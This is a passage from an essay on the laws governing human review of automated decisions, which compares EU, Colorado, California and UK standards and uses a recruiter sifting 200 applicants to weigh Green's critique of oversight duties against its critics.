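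The Act doesn't define "primarily", and it sets no conditions for the reviewer's time, training or expertise. But once someone shows that an employer used such software for a decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which would do little by itself to deter a large company.

Hiring in California comes under separate privacy regulations, described in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (Argento, 2025). They generally apply to medium-sized and large businesses whose software replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. For the software not to count as a replacement, the person deciding must know how to interpret its output, analyse that output together with other relevant information, and have authority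 to change the decision. Companies that already use such software for these decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | AI Act | Colorado, to rebut the presumption | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Substantial information besides the output | The data behind the output, or other evidence |
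| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | What is reasonably necessary | Not mentioned |
| Competence | Able to change the decision | Competence and training | Subject expertise | Not mentioned |
| Authority | To change the decision | To override the output | To conduct an independent review | To block use of the output |

Time is missing from three of the four columns, although a reviewer without it can't make much use of the rest.

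### The UK committee's standard

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a new AI law in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), with an independent oversight body and a duty to tell people when AI could significantly affect them. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee thinks a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the output properly.

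Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer who can reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is demanding, because in the experiments with witness statements, people who had correctly judged a case alone often changed their minds after seeing a wrong rating. A strict reading might therefore require reviewers to decide before they see the score. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

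British law already has similar wording. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The committee wants stronger safeguards, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, told it that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

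The report has no legal force. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

### The recruiter and her 200 applicants

The recruiter made a human decision about some applicants but not others. She decided to read 20 applications, but the software selected them. She saw only the list positions of the other 180 applicants.

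In the EU, Article 22 very probably covers those 180 rejections. The employer could argue that automatic sifting was necessary, and the 2018 guidelines accept this argument for a company with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is weak for 200 applications, because the recruiter could have read them in 40 hours, or about a working week, at 12 minutes each.

In Colorado the employer couldn't rebut the presumption for the 180, because she considered only the ranking. Each of them should get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a review. If all 180 asked and the employer agreed, the reviews would take 36 hours at 12 minutes each, all the time the software had saved. In California the privacy regulations would probably apply if the employer is large enough. SB 947 would matter only later, for example if the employer used software to dismiss someone it had hired.

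The other 20 are harder to judge. She read their applications, and we can assume she understood the job and could invite whomever she liked. If she invited the five with the highest scores, she may have read carefully and agreed with the software, or she may have skimmed the 20 CVs and trusted the scores. The result and the log are the same in both cases.

Her notes would be better evidence. If she had hidden the scores, written two lines on each of the 20 and only then looked at the numbers, her employer could show what she thought before the software could sway her, though the notes would not cover the 180. In August, Colorado's attorney general asked for comments on two possible standards, one of which would have let employers rebut the presumption with this kind of evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026).

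### Green's case against oversight duties

All these rules assume that a person with the right information, time and authority will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 such policies.

1. The policies rely on people to correct an algorithm's errors and biases.
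2. Evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The duty therefore gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool that it could not have defended by itself, because a person will check each result.
4. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it, although she had the least influence over its design.

Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

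The second step is the most open to dispute. Reviewers often defer to wrong outputs, but the Allegheny workers resisted faulty scores, and some judges did better than the bail algorithm. Green can accept such cases, since his remedy only requires the agency to show that its own reviewers perform well.

The fourth step applies better inside an organisation than in court. Under Article 22 the employer answers for an unlawful decision, and the Dutch authority fined Uber rather than its risk team. But a company can still dismiss the recruiter who approved a bad rejection and continue using the software.

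Two later papers defend a role for human reviewers. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that reviewers do many jobs besides correcting errors. They may slow a process down, give reasons, take responsibility or be someone the applicant can talk to. Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't show that they fail at these other jobs, so the three recommend that lawmakers state which job they want done and equip reviewers for it. This is a good argument against abolishing review, but a weaker answer to Green's third step. An agency that promises oversight when it only provides someone to talk to gives the false reassurance he describes.

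In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux proposes designing the institution to allow for reviewers who may be biased or careless. Reviewers would have to justify their decisions, decide some matters jointly, serve for limited periods and be subject to outside checks. Laux and Green agree on much because both look beyond the individual reviewer. But joint decisions may help less than they seem to if both reviewers see the same score before considering the case.

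Colorado's rules partly adopt Green's remedy by making employers prove the conditions of a review. But neither those rules nor SB 947 requires employers to show that their reviewers catch wrong scores. The recruiter's employer could test this by swapping the scores of a few strong and weak applicants in a practice list and seeing whom she invites. If she follows the swapped scores, her review will do little to protect real applicants, even with more time and a certificate of training.
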